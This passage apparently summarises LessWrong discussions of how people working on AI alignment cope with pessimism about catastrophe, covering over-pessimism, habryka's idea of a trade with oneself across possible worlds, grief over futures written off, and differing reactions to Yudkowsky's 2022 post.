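The writer also notes that people can become too pessimistic. Uncertainty is hard to bear, and bad news hurts less if they have already given up, so they are tempted to raise their estimate of doom until it feels settled. Depression also makes predictions more pessimistic. This error is the opposite of a comfortable improbability, but it can also lead someone to adopt a desperate plan.

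The writer takes an idea about how hard to work from habryka, who suggested imagining a trade with yourself in other possible worlds. You work very hard in worlds where effort makes a large difference, and in return you spend more time on hobbies in worlds where it doesn't. Yudkowsky had done something like this by 2022, when he was taking some time off. The trade suits someone making small, steady improvements better than someone with a real chance of a breakthrough.

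Another LessWrong writer thinks the habit of looking only at winnable futures is harmful over a long period. A player can ignore lost games because they have friends, music and the rest of life to return to. For someone whose whole life has become the game, each piece of bad news shrinks the part of the future they let themselves care about, and they never properly grieve for what they have shut out.

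The writer is describing both a mood and a mistake about payoffs. Someone who gives humanity a 5% chance of surviving a catastrophe expected in ten years believes there is a 95% chance that those ten years are all they will get. They should take this into account when deciding whether to see friends or have a child.

People also react differently to the same grim message. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2022 post said it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, while another expected it to harm some readers psychologically. These are all personal accounts, and they probably leave out many of the people the strain affected most, since people who have quit the field are less likely to write guides to staying in it.
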